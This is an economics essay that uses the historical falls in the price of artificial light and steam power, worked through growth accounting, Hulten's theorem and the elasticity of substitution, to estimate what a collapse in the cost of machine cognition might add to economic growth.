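# What past collapses in the cost of a key input predict about cheap machine cognition

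## How a cheaper input raises output, and what limits the gain

Since the Industrial Revolution, several inputs that most of the economy uses have become many times cheaper, including artificial light, mechanical power, transport, computing and DNA sequencing. Economists have tried to estimate how much growth followed. The price of machine cognition, meaning mental work done by AI systems and bought by the unit of computing or text, is now collapsing too. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis put the fall so far at roughly a thousandfold, in an abstract that Taylor (2026) reprints in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. If thinking becomes as cheap as light did, the gain in output could be anywhere from small to explosive, depending mainly on how much of all spending goes to thinking and how readily cheap thinking can replace everything else.

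The Stanford economist Charles Jones described two scenarios in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In the first, billions of AI research assistants automate most cognitive work and invent better chips, robots and medicines, and growth rises far above anything on record. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the second scenario, AI is another great invention that leaves the growth trend unchanged, as US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity and the internet spread. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Jones's example that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million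 times more productive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

### Measuring what a technology adds

The cost share of an input is the fraction of a firm's or an economy's total spending that goes to that input. Software, for example, accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Economists use cost shares as weights when they add up improvements in different parts of an economy.

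Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes it directly. Economists obtain it through growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into the parts that more labour and more capital can explain and a remainder:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give average shares for US private business since 1950 of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. Growth in inputs then explains (0.35 × 3) + (0.65 × 1) = 1.7 points of output growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Actual TFP growth averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. TFP growth includes better management, measurement error and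 anything else the inputs don't capture, as well as invention.

Economists can adapt growth accounting to isolate the contribution of one technology. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, separates the capital that embodies the new technology from all other capital, and TFP growth in the industry that supplies that capital from TFP growth elsewhere. A new machine can then add to growth because firms install more of it per worker or because its makers learn to produce it more cheaply. It can also have spillovers, as when factory owners rearrange their buildings around it, but these are much harder to measure, and Crafts does not try to estimate them. He also cautions that growth accounting gives the contribution of the new capital after the fact. It is harder to determine how much slower growth would have been without the technology, because the money would have gone into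 something else.

Economic historians often start from a different measure, the social saving, which is the extra resources an economy would need to do the same work with the older technology, as a share of GDP. Robert Fogel popularized it in 1964 with his study of American railways. To calculate the saving, historians take the quantity of the service that people actually used, price it by the old method and by the new one, and subtract. Crafts shows how this connects to TFP. If wages and other input costs hold steady, the real price of a service falls at the same rate as its producers' TFP grows. Historians can therefore use prices in place of data on inputs and outputs, which is useful for the nineteenth century because price records survive better than almost any others.

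This measure uses the quantity people bought at the new, lower price, but they would have bought less at the old one. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, therefore compares it with consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, which Leunig regards as the best definition of what a new technology is worth. The two measures may be close when a price halves but can differ greatly when it falls a hundredfold, as the arithmetic below shows.

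### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when an industry becomes slightly more productive, total output grows by the industry's productivity gain times its sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 5% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, GDP rises by 0.05%. These shares add up to more than one across the economy because firms sell to one another.

Oddly, the theorem's result does not depend on supply chains, how easy it is to find substitutes, or how quickly workers change jobs. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains why. Under perfect competition, every buyer of a good values the last unit at its price, so sales measure what a little more of the good is worth. Shifting a little of it from one buyer to another leaves the total value unchanged, because the first buyer loses as much as the second gains.

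Hulten's rule is reliable only for small shocks. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the electricity industry, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. The rule implies that a disaster in either would do equal harm, but hardly anyone would believe that of a large disaster, because shoppers can go to another store, while factories, hospitals and Walmart itself cannot run without electricity. The same problem arose with oil in the 1970s. As supply shrank, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further shock of a given size did about four times the damage. Once Baqaee and Farhi allowed for the changing share, their estimate of the world output lost to the oil shocks rose from 0.23% to 0.61%.

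A collapse in cost works through the same mechanism in reverse. An essential input's share grows as the input becomes scarce, so each further loss does more harm, and shrinks as it becomes abundant, so each further improvement helps less. Hulten's rule therefore understates the harm from a large loss and overstates the benefit from a large gain when inputs are complements, meaning that they are needed together. For substitutes, both errors are reversed.

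The theorem fails even for small changes when markets are distorted. Where a seller has market power, price exceeds cost, so sales no longer measure value, and moving resources between firms can raise or lower total output. Baqaee and his co-authors found that gaining 1% more suppliers lowered Belgian manufacturers' unit costs by about 0.3%, an effect that would be zero in a perfectly competitive economy. They also found that turnover among suppliers could account for around half of Belgian productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. The simple sum can therefore miss gains as well as exaggerate them, which matters particularly for the American railways.

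### A large fall in price

When an input's price falls tenfold or a hundredfold, Hulten's rule must be adjusted for the change in that input's share. That change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the rest. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements and each is essential.

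The derivation is short. Choose units so that all prices start at 1, and let the input take a share s of spending. Its price then falls to 1/k, so that it is k times cheaper. Buyers now use k^σ times as much of it, relative to everything else, and pay 1/k as much for each unit. Relative spending on it therefore changes by a factor of k^σ ÷ k, which is k^(−(1−σ)). If σ is the same at every price, the lowest cost of making one unit of output falls from 1 to

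c = [(1−s) + s·k^(−(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

The economy has as much labour and capital as before. If the resources that once made the expensive input are free to move to other work, the same total outlay buys 1/c times as much output, and output is multiplied by

[(1−s) + s·k^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

Baqaee and Farhi derive the same formula, in different notation, for an economy in which workers move freely between industries. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes k^s. This is the Cobb–Douglas case common in textbooks, in which cost shares stay constant and Hulten's rule, applied to logarithms, is exact for changes of any size.

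The table works the formula for an input that begins with 5% of spending.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in output, input 10 times cheaper | 6.0% | 12% | 23% |
| Gain in output, input 100 times cheaper | 7.3% | 26% | 110% |
| Gain in output, input 1,000 times cheaper | 7.5% | 41% | 541% |
| Gain in output, input free | 7.6% | no limit | no limit |
| Cost share after a hundredfold fall | 0.2% | 5% | 34% |

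The columns differ only in σ, yet the same hundredfold fall in price, for an input of the same initial size, makes the economy 7% richer in one column and more than doubles it in another.

In the complements column, the gain has a ceiling. As k grows without limit, the second term in the bracket vanishes and output approaches (1−s)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its old level. For s = 5% and σ = 0.3, that is a gain of just under 8%. An economy that spent 5% of its resources on the input can spend that 5% on other things once the input is free. If the inputs combined in fixed proportions, the gain would be 1/0.95 − 1, or 5.3%. A σ of 0.3 adds about two points because people also use the free input to replace a little of the others. Jones's remark that infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer follows the same logic. Most of the gain comes early: the first tenfold fall in cost delivers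 6.0 of the possible 7.6 points, while going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold fall adds only 0.2. In the substitutes column, each tenfold fall adds more than the one before.

These figures assume that workers and capital leave the cheapened industry. If they cannot leave, Baqaee and Farhi's formulas put the gain from a hundredfold rise in the industry's productivity at about 2% at σ = 0.3 and 65% at σ = 1.5, while the gain at σ = 1 is unchanged at 26%. With complements, the economy then produces too much of one good, using workers who could have been useful elsewhere. Since retraining and relocation take years, a cheap complement might raise output by 2% at first and by 7% eventually.

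The table also shows how far social saving can overstate the gain from a cheaper input. If σ = 0.3 and the price falls a hundredfold, the input ends up absorbing 0.2% of spending. Buying the same quantity at the old price would cost a hundred times as much, so the social saving is about 21% of GDP, while the true gain is 7%. At σ = 1, the social saving is 495% and the true gain is 26%. The two measures agree only if people would have used the input in fixed proportions whatever its price. Historical estimates of social saving are therefore best read as upper bounds, and they can be useless for a service whose price fell by a very large factor.

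Much therefore depends on the value of σ, for which economists have only indirect evidence. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between the tasks that make up production. They rely on studies of substitution between capital and labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can respond to a cheap machine by giving it more tasks. Baqaee and Farhi cite work on whole industries that finds values well below one and sometimes close to zero, but they add that firms within an industry are usually substitutes for one another. For example, a gas lamp easily replaces a candle, but light does not replace the building it illuminates. The elasticity for machine cognition may likewise be high against a human analyst's hours and low against land, energy or laboratory time, so forecasters who base σ on different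 comparisons will disagree.

### What happens to the cost share

Because σ is so hard to estimate directly, it helps that a collapse in price leaves a visible trace. After the fall the input's share of spending is

s·k^(−(1−σ)) ÷ [(1−s) + s·k^(−(1−σ))]

which is smaller than s if σ is below one and larger if σ is above one. Behind the algebra is a simple contest between price and quantity. If the price drops by 99% and people buy 25 times as much, spending on the input falls; if they buy a thousand times as much, it rises. So for any input that became much cheaper one can ask whether its share of total spending went down or up. A falling share points to complements and a gain that levels off. A rising share points to substitutes and a gain that keeps building.

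Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to computers. The share of US business income that went to computer capital rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously throughout. They read this as evidence that σ is below one. That seems the natural reading of the whole period, despite the rise in the late 1990s.

The test has a weakness that the late 1990s may illustrate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe two opposing effects. Falling prices reduce automated work's share, while the spread of automation to new tasks increases it, so the share can rise overall even if every pair of tasks is complementary. The share can also change because people's tastes shift as they grow richer. A rising share can therefore mean either substitution or complements whose range of uses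 is still widening, and only a rise from substitution can continue after the new uses run out. A share that falls for decades while the quantity grows rapidly is easier to interpret.

The money that leaves a cheapened industry goes to whatever did not get cheaper. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967 in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, and economists now call it Baumol's cost disease. The standard example, repeated in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, is the string quartet. Four musicians need as long to play Beethoven as they did in his lifetime, but they must earn enough to keep them from taking jobs in industries where productivity has soared, so concerts grow more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The slow industries take up a growing share of total spending, and average productivity growth falls towards theirs. Baqaee and Farhi calculate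 that this shift reduced the growth of US total factor productivity by a cumulative 20 percentage points from 1948 to 2014. Aghion and his co-authors conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

### From a one-time gain to faster growth

Every figure in the table is a one-time change in the level of output. Spread over 20 years, a gain of 7% adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, and even the 110% gain adds less than four percentage points. The formula omits some effects, most of which would make the total larger.

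Capital can enlarge the gain, because a richer economy saves and invests more, and the additional machines raise output again. In the simplest growth model that Aghion and his co-authors use, this multiplies the effect of a productivity gain by 1/(1 − capital's share), or about 1.5 at a share of 0.35, which would turn a 7% gain into roughly 11%. Invention can enlarge it too. General-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and information technology, have many uses, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Those inventions cheapen other inputs, which the formula holds fixed. Crafts notes that such technologies typically add very little to growth at first, that their largest effects may come decades later, and that these effects fade once the possibilities run out.

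Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate and enough to double the economy in under three years. In some models, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If Hulten's rule is applied continuously, using the current cost share at each moment, an input that held a steady 5% of spending would have to become about 190 times cheaper every year to produce 30% growth by itself. An input with half of all spending would need to fall in price by only about 41% a year. Software accounts for far less than half of spending, whereas human labour of all kinds earns about 65% of US business income, so it matters a great deal whether machine cognition is a cheaper kind of software or a replacement for workers.

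If machines could do nearly all work, including building more machines, the fixed supply of labour assumed in the formula would also stop limiting output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and finds that growth typically speeds up while labour's share of income falls.

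## Artificial light since 1800

Fouquet and Pearson estimate in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012) that the real price of artificial light in Britain fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. Yet this fall is hard to detect in the growth statistics, mainly because people seem never to have spent much more than 2% of their income on light. Demand also became less responsive to price in the twentieth century, when the price was falling fastest, and official statistics left out much of the gain that did occur.

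### The price of a lumen-hour

Price statistics usually track products such as candles, gas and bulbs. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, instead priced light itself, by the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how fast a lamp gives off light, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for an hour. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens, so it takes about 77 hours to produce 1,000 lumen-hours.

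Nordhaus began with how much light each kind of lamp gets from its fuel. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists his figures as 0.06 lumens per watt for a sesame-oil lamp, 0.10 for a spermaceti candle and 0.25 for an early gas lamp. The 1883 filament bulb produced 2.6, its 1990 successor about 14, and the 1992 compact fluorescent bulb about 68. Dividing the price of the fuel by the lamp's efficiency gives the price of a lumen-hour, and dividing that by the hourly wage gives its price in working time.

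Fouquet's *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions* reports that a typical British gas lamp of the late 1820s gave 130 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of gas, and a mantle lamp of 1916 gave 870. It also reports that, over roughly the same period, the price of a million lumen-hours of gaslight fell 68-fold, from £2,700 to £40 in the money of 2000. Better lamps cut the price a little under sevenfold and cheaper gas cut it a further tenfold, so anyone who tracked only the price of gas would have missed a large part of the change.

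The method leaves out the cost of the lamp, but this omission matters little for modern lighting. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) gives the example of a compact fluorescent bulb that cost $3 and used about $19 of electricity over its life.

The table gives the price of light in working time. The Babylonian and 1992 figures come from Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), which states them for the light a 75-watt bulb gives in an hour, or roughly 1,000 lumen-hours. The kerosene figure is rougher. It comes from the broadcaster WFDD's interview with Nordhaus, which gives five hours of light for a day's work, taken here as ten hours.

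| Period and light source | Work needed to buy about 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Palaeolithic, wood fire | 58 hours |
| Babylon, oil lamp | 41 hours |
| About 1800, candles | 5 hours |
| Nineteenth century, kerosene lamp | 2 hours |
| 1992, compact fluorescent bulb | under 1 second |

Progress in lighting was very slow for thousands of years. From 1800 to 1992, the working time needed to buy a given amount of light fell at least 18,000-fold. The real price fell less, because wages also rose.

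### What a price index misses

Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, an error of nearly 4% a year over the period to 1992. Fouquet, describing the same study, puts the error from using fuel prices alone at a factor of 25 to 750, so the size of the error depends a good deal on the comparison.

The error arises because an index compares the price of the same item at two dates, and a new item has no earlier price. Statisticians usually link the new item in, leaving the index unchanged when it enters and counting only its later price changes. When a household switched from candles to gas, its light immediately became much cheaper, but a linked index would have shown no change. New goods also tend to enter late. Reason (1997) notes that video recorders entered the US consumer price index only in 1987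 and mobile phones only in 1998, after their prices had dropped a long way. Statisticians adjust some prices for quality, notably those of computers, but nobody did this for the candle and the gas lamp.

Historians calculate real wages by dividing money wages by a price index, so an index that rises too fast makes real wages appear to grow more slowly than they did. Much of what people now buy did not exist in 1800. Nordhaus argued that if indexes handled other new goods as badly as they handled light, real wages, and therefore living standards, have grown much more than the standard histories show.

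How far official figures understate the growth in real incomes depends on the bias in price indexes across all goods, which economists have estimated only for recent decades. Members of the Boskin Commission, which a US Senate committee appointed in 1995 to examine the consumer price index, estimated that the index overstated inflation by about one percentage point a year, so measured inflation of 3% meant a true rise in the cost of living of about 2% (Boskin, Dulberger and Gordon). Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, still put the bias at 1.0 point or more after allowing for new products and longer lives. If a bias of one point had persisted since 1800, it would have compounded to a factor of about seven, and the measured tenfold rise in British income per head would really have been about seventyfold.

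There are good reasons to doubt a number like that. A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that the commission had done little original research and relied heavily on conjecture and old evidence. Its estimate also does not directly cover the nineteenth century. Light is an extreme case, too. Fouquet and Pearson report that the British price of light fell 30-fold in the nineteenth century, while the cost of passenger transport fell threefold and the cost of heating fell by only 40%. Fouquet's figures show that households spent considerably more on each of transport and heating than on light. The study of light therefore shows that the bias can be enormous for a single service, but it is much weaker evidence about the average.

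### Two centuries of British demand

Fouquet and Pearson combined records of fuel prices, fuel use and lamp efficiency into a series that begins in 1711. The last column of the table is their price multiplied by their figure for use per head, then divided by income.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (£ of 2000) | Income per head (£ of 2000) | Light used per head (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Share of income spent on light |
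|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 14,500 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 13 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | 18 | 5,400 | 3,100 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average Briton used as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours, or about a quarter of an hour each night. By 2000 the average Briton used as much in a year, including light in offices and streets, as a 100-watt bulb gives when left on day and night for eleven months.

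New lamps took decades to spread. Gas replaced tallow candles between the 1810s and about 1850, but many households could not afford the pipes until suppliers introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s. Poorer families began using kerosene in the 1860s. Edison's and Swan's electric bulbs appeared around 1880, but gas companies responded with a much better lamp, so electric light did not become cheaper than gaslight until the 1920s.

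Demand for light became more responsive to price and income during the nineteenth century, then less so in the twentieth. Fouquet and Pearson estimated both responses for every fifty-year window and averaged the results. Until the 1840s, a 10% fall in price led people to use about 12% more light. This increase peaked at 17% in the 1860s and fell to about 5% by the 1930s. The response to income varied more. A 10% rise in income increased the use of light by about 7% in the early nineteenth century, 33% in the 1880s and 1890s, and 3% around 2000. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that light at first only helped people finish their chores. Once it was good and cheap enough for people to work, study and socialize in the evening, they wanted a great deal of it. By about 1950 those activities were ordinary, and additional light brought less benefit.

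The authors concede that these estimates may be artefacts of their method, and they discarded some implausible ones for the 1850s and 1860s. But the raw totals show the same pattern. Use per head grew about 230-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth. If demand had risen in exact proportion to income and to the fall in price, use per head would have grown less than 60-fold and about 500-fold respectively.

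Using data on several countries over three centuries, Tsao, Waide and Saunders concluded instead that people spend a constant fraction of income on light, whatever it costs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cheaper light may encourage more use*, which announced a later paper by Tsao and others, puts this fraction at 0.72% of GDP, both in England in 1700 and in rich countries today. The fit looks very close on a chart, but the chart covers a more than hundred-thousandfold range in the use of light, so a sevenfold difference in the share is barely visible. While 0.72% is a reasonable average, the British rows of their own table imply that the share fell from 2.1% in 1900 to 1.0% in 1950 and 0.3% in 2000.

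The two sets of British figures differ for the early nineteenth century. Tsao and his co-authors' numbers imply a share of 1.7% in 1800, against 0.5% in the table above, so the share may have risen fourfold by 1900 or hardly at all. Both sets show a steep fall after that. By the cost-share test, light behaved until about 1900 like a substitute, or like a complement for which people were still finding new uses, and afterwards like an ordinary complement. If the price alone caused the later decline, the elasticity of substitution in the twentieth century was between 0.5 and 0.7, close to Fouquet and Pearson's direct estimate of the response to price.

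LEDs have not yet provided a clean test of whether demand for light has levelled off. Tsao and his colleagues at Sandia expected people to respond to cheaper light mainly by using more of it. The US Department of Energy instead forecast a 40% cut in energy use in 2030, according to LEDs Magazine's *DOE releases a report projecting the energy savings* (2014). Outdoor light has kept growing. Big Think reports that artificial light in the sky grew 34% brighter from 2014 to 2022, or nearly 4% a year, which is only a little faster than world output usually grows. But this covers only light that escapes upwards, and in Britain the price of light has scarcely moved. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, using a newer version of Fouquet's series, gives £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, while the older version gives £2.50 in 2000. An LED gives more than twice as much light per unit of electricity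 as the average British lamp of 2000, so more expensive electricity or the slow replacement of old lamps must have offset most of the improvement.

### Why growth barely registered it

The formula for a large fall in price gives a rough estimate of how much cheaper light could have added to output. On Fouquet and Pearson's figures, the 32-fold fall in the nineteenth century was worth about 4% of output, and the hundredfold fall in the twentieth was worth about another 4%. Using Tsao and his co-authors' higher shares raises the total to around 12%. Over two centuries, this comes to roughly 0.05 percentage points of growth a year, which would have been hard to detect even in perfect statistics when British income per head was growing by about 1.1% a year.

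The small cost share explains most of this, but satiation mattered too. If demand in the twentieth century had stayed as responsive to price as the nineteenth-century figures in the table imply, with an elasticity of about 1.4, the same hundredfold fall in price would have raised output by about 29%, and light would now take 11% of all spending. Instead, people bought fifty times as much light in 2000 as in 1900 but spent a much smaller share of their income on it.

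Some of the gain also went unrecorded. When a factory or shop saves on lighting, the benefit shows up in GDP because the money and labour go into producing something else. A household's brighter evenings enter real GDP only through the price index, which left out most of the fall in the price of light. For a service that makes up 1% of spending, correcting an error as large as the one Nordhaus estimated would add about 7% to real income over two centuries. That is nearly as large as the whole gain on the lower estimate, but too small to change the history of growth. Mismeasurement matters far more if the prices of many other goods have similar errors.

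Even with a perfect price index, GDP would leave out consumer surplus, because it values every lumen-hour at the price of the last one. Fouquet estimated the surplus from light using the high prices people once paid for small amounts of it, adjusted for later income growth. He puts it at 1% of GDP in 1800, 10% in 1900 and 13% in 1950, after which it declined. At its peak, the benefit was worth many times what people spent on light. He advises readers to trust the trend more than the value for any one year. The figures compare having light with having none, so they also reflect the greater value richer people place on it.

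Light may also have helped the economy in ways that neither the formula nor consumer surplus captures, such as by making night shifts and evening classes practical or by creating the first market for the power stations that later ran factory motors. Using statistical tests, Fouquet and Pearson found that income affected the use of light, but not that the use of light affected income. They had expected this because lighting was such a small part of the economy, and such a test could easily miss an effect of a few hundredths of a percentage point a year.

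## Steam power in Britain, 1760–1910

Steam power in Britain became roughly fifteen times cheaper between 1760 and 1910. The price of light fell further in the nineteenth century alone, but mines, mills, railways and ships came to run on steam. Even so, Crafts estimates that steam in all its forms added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker, a peak reached some 80 years after James Watt's engine. Some historians of energy argue that such estimates leave out the most important fact, which is that growth would eventually have stopped without coal.

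### A more efficient engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which pumped water out of mines from the early eighteenth century, filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Each stroke chilled the cylinder, so reheating it wasted much of the next charge of steam. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), the early engines used so much coal that only coal mines could run them, by burning pieces too small to sell. Their operators gradually reduced consumption to about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the work that one horsepower does in an hour. Between 1769 and 1772, the engineer John Smeaton cut this to 17.6 pounds by fine-tuning every part of the machine.

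Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the used steam in a separate chamber so that the cylinder stayed hot. It needed about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, 2.4 times less than the ordinary Newcomen engine, but it still worked at low pressure. In a high-pressure engine the steam itself pushes the piston, and it does more work per pound of coal as it expands. Crafts reports that high pressure cut consumption to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth, about a sixth of what Watt's engine needed.

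### What a horsepower cost

The annual costs in the table include labour, interest and depreciation as well as coal. Crafts compiled them from several historians' work. They apply to a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap, except for the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine in a mine.

| Year | Price of an engine, per horsepower (£) | Annual cost per horsepower (£) | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Water power in Britain (horsepower) |
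|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 42 | 33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 56 | 20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 60 | 20.4 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | 25 | 8.0 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1910 (power: 1907) | 15 | 4.0 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

These costs are not adjusted for inflation. Prices in general rose a good deal before 1800, so the real cost fell faster than the table shows. The fifteenfold fall comes from compounding Crafts's annual rates of real cost reduction, and is equivalent to a halving about every 38 years. The annual cost of a steam horsepower to American manufacturers also fell, by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s.

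Use of steam power grew much faster than its cost fell, so the share of national income going to the owners of stationary steam engines rose from 0.1% in the late eighteenth century to 2.2% after 1870. By the cost-share test, steam behaved like a substitute or like a complement for which people were still finding new uses. It was probably a substitute first and a complement later. At first it competed with water wheels, but by 1870 it already supplied 90% of the power in the table, so most of the later growth must have come from factories and mines using more power.

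### The contribution to growth

Crafts estimates the social saving from cheaper steam and then converts it into a growth rate. The steps for 1870 to 1910 are as follows.

1. In the prices of 1900, a horsepower cost £8.0 ÷ 1.015 = £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 ÷ 1.002 = £4.0 in 1910.
2. The real saving is therefore £3.9 a year for each horsepower.
3. With 9.659 million horsepower installed, the economy saved £37.67 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP.
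4. Spread over 40 years, this comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

The social saving of 1.84% of GDP is an upper bound, as all social savings are. The figures imply that steam power cost about 1.9% of GDP in 1910. If spending on steam power had been the same share of GDP at the higher cost, the gain would have been 1.3% of GDP.

Firms also installed more steam power, which added to the contribution from cheaper power. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and multiplying this by steam's 2.2% share of income gives another 0.09 points. This brings the stationary engine's total contribution after 1870 to 0.14 points a year. The next table gives the totals for each period. The steamship figures come from Crafts's 2004 version of the study.

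| Period | Stationary engines | Engines and railways | Engines, railways and steamships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

*Percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker.*

At its peak, steam supplied roughly a third of the growth in British output per worker, which Crafts's accounts imply was only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. Steam's contribution was small beside modern growth rates, and Crafts points out that it never matched what computing added in the United States even before the 1990s. Over 150 years, the last column adds up to a gain of about 29% in output per worker, of which stationary engines alone account for about 10%. By comparison, cheaper light was worth between 8% and 12% over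 two centuries.

### Why it took eighty years

In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, his engine had hardly affected the economy. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. One reason is competition from water power, whose capacity more than doubled between 1760 and 1830 and which remained cheaper than steam in most of the textile industry until the 1830s. Steam capacity did not match water capacity nationally until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock.

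Another reason is that steam power stopped getting cheaper for Manchester mill owners, who paid as much for a horsepower in 1830 as in 1800. Engines kept improving in Cornwall, where tin mines paid high prices for coal and engineers such as Arthur Woolf experimented with high-pressure steam. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mill owners did not copy them, because coal was cheap there, the Cornish engines cost more to install, and cotton machinery needed a more reliable source of power. High-pressure steam became worthwhile in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into developing high-pressure engines after 1850, once the new theory of heat had explained why they saved fuel.

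The 80 years therefore reflect the time it took to make steam cheap more than any delay in adopting it once it was. The real cost of steam power fell fastest between 1850 and 1870, at about 3.5% a year, and steam's total contribution to growth peaked in the same two decades. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used practically none. The contribution from stationary engines alone was still rising just before the First World War.

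### What the accounts leave out

The estimates exclude spillovers to other industries, which Crafts thinks were negligible before 1850. Spillovers would most likely have appeared in textiles, but von Tunzelmann showed that inventors had developed all the major textile machines for other sources of power.

The omission could matter more after 1850. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2004), in *A General-Purpose Technology at Work*, study the Corliss engine, whose improved valves saved fuel and delivered power smoothly and continuously. As Crafts summarizes their argument, the engine let manufacturers build larger plants and locate near one another, so they could share suppliers and workers. A factory that depends on a river has much less choice of site. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861, so gains of this kind would raise steam's late peak without moving it into the Industrial Revolution.

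Early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and had to give up much of their cargo space to fuel. By 1914 consumption had fallen to 1.25 pounds. The longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles in 1870, but by the 1890s steamers could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East or California. Crafts's estimate for steamships, 0.10 points a year after 1870, includes the ships and their falling costs but not what Britain gained by specializing more as trade became cheaper.

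The estimates may also be too high, because the money invested in steam might have earned nearly the same return elsewhere. Robert Fogel would therefore have counted only the fall in costs and left out the extra capital. That would reduce the stationary engine's gain over 150 years from 10% to about 4%.

### Whether growth needed coal

By 1800 only about a tenth of England's coal went into steam engines, according to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Most of the rest supplied heat, which Crafts's figures for steam do not cover. The larger dispute is about what would have happened to Britain without this coal.

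The historian E. A. Wrigley argues in VoxEU's *Industrial revolution energy revolution* that growth in every earlier economy was limited because almost all its energy came from plants. Food and fodder powered people and animals, wood supplied heat, and growing all of these took land. Smelting as much iron with charcoal as Britain produced in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole country in woodland. Coal removed the limit on heat, and the steam engine then removed the limit on mechanical power. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half in the 1700s and 92% in the 1850s. Wrigley thinks historians have focused too much on how growth began and too little on why it continued when Adam Smith and David Ricardo had expected it to stop.

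*The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) describes Robert Allen's version of the argument, which is that Britain's unusually cheap coal and unusually high wages made it profitable to replace workers with coal-burning machines, even very inefficient ones. Later improvements made the same machines profitable in other countries.

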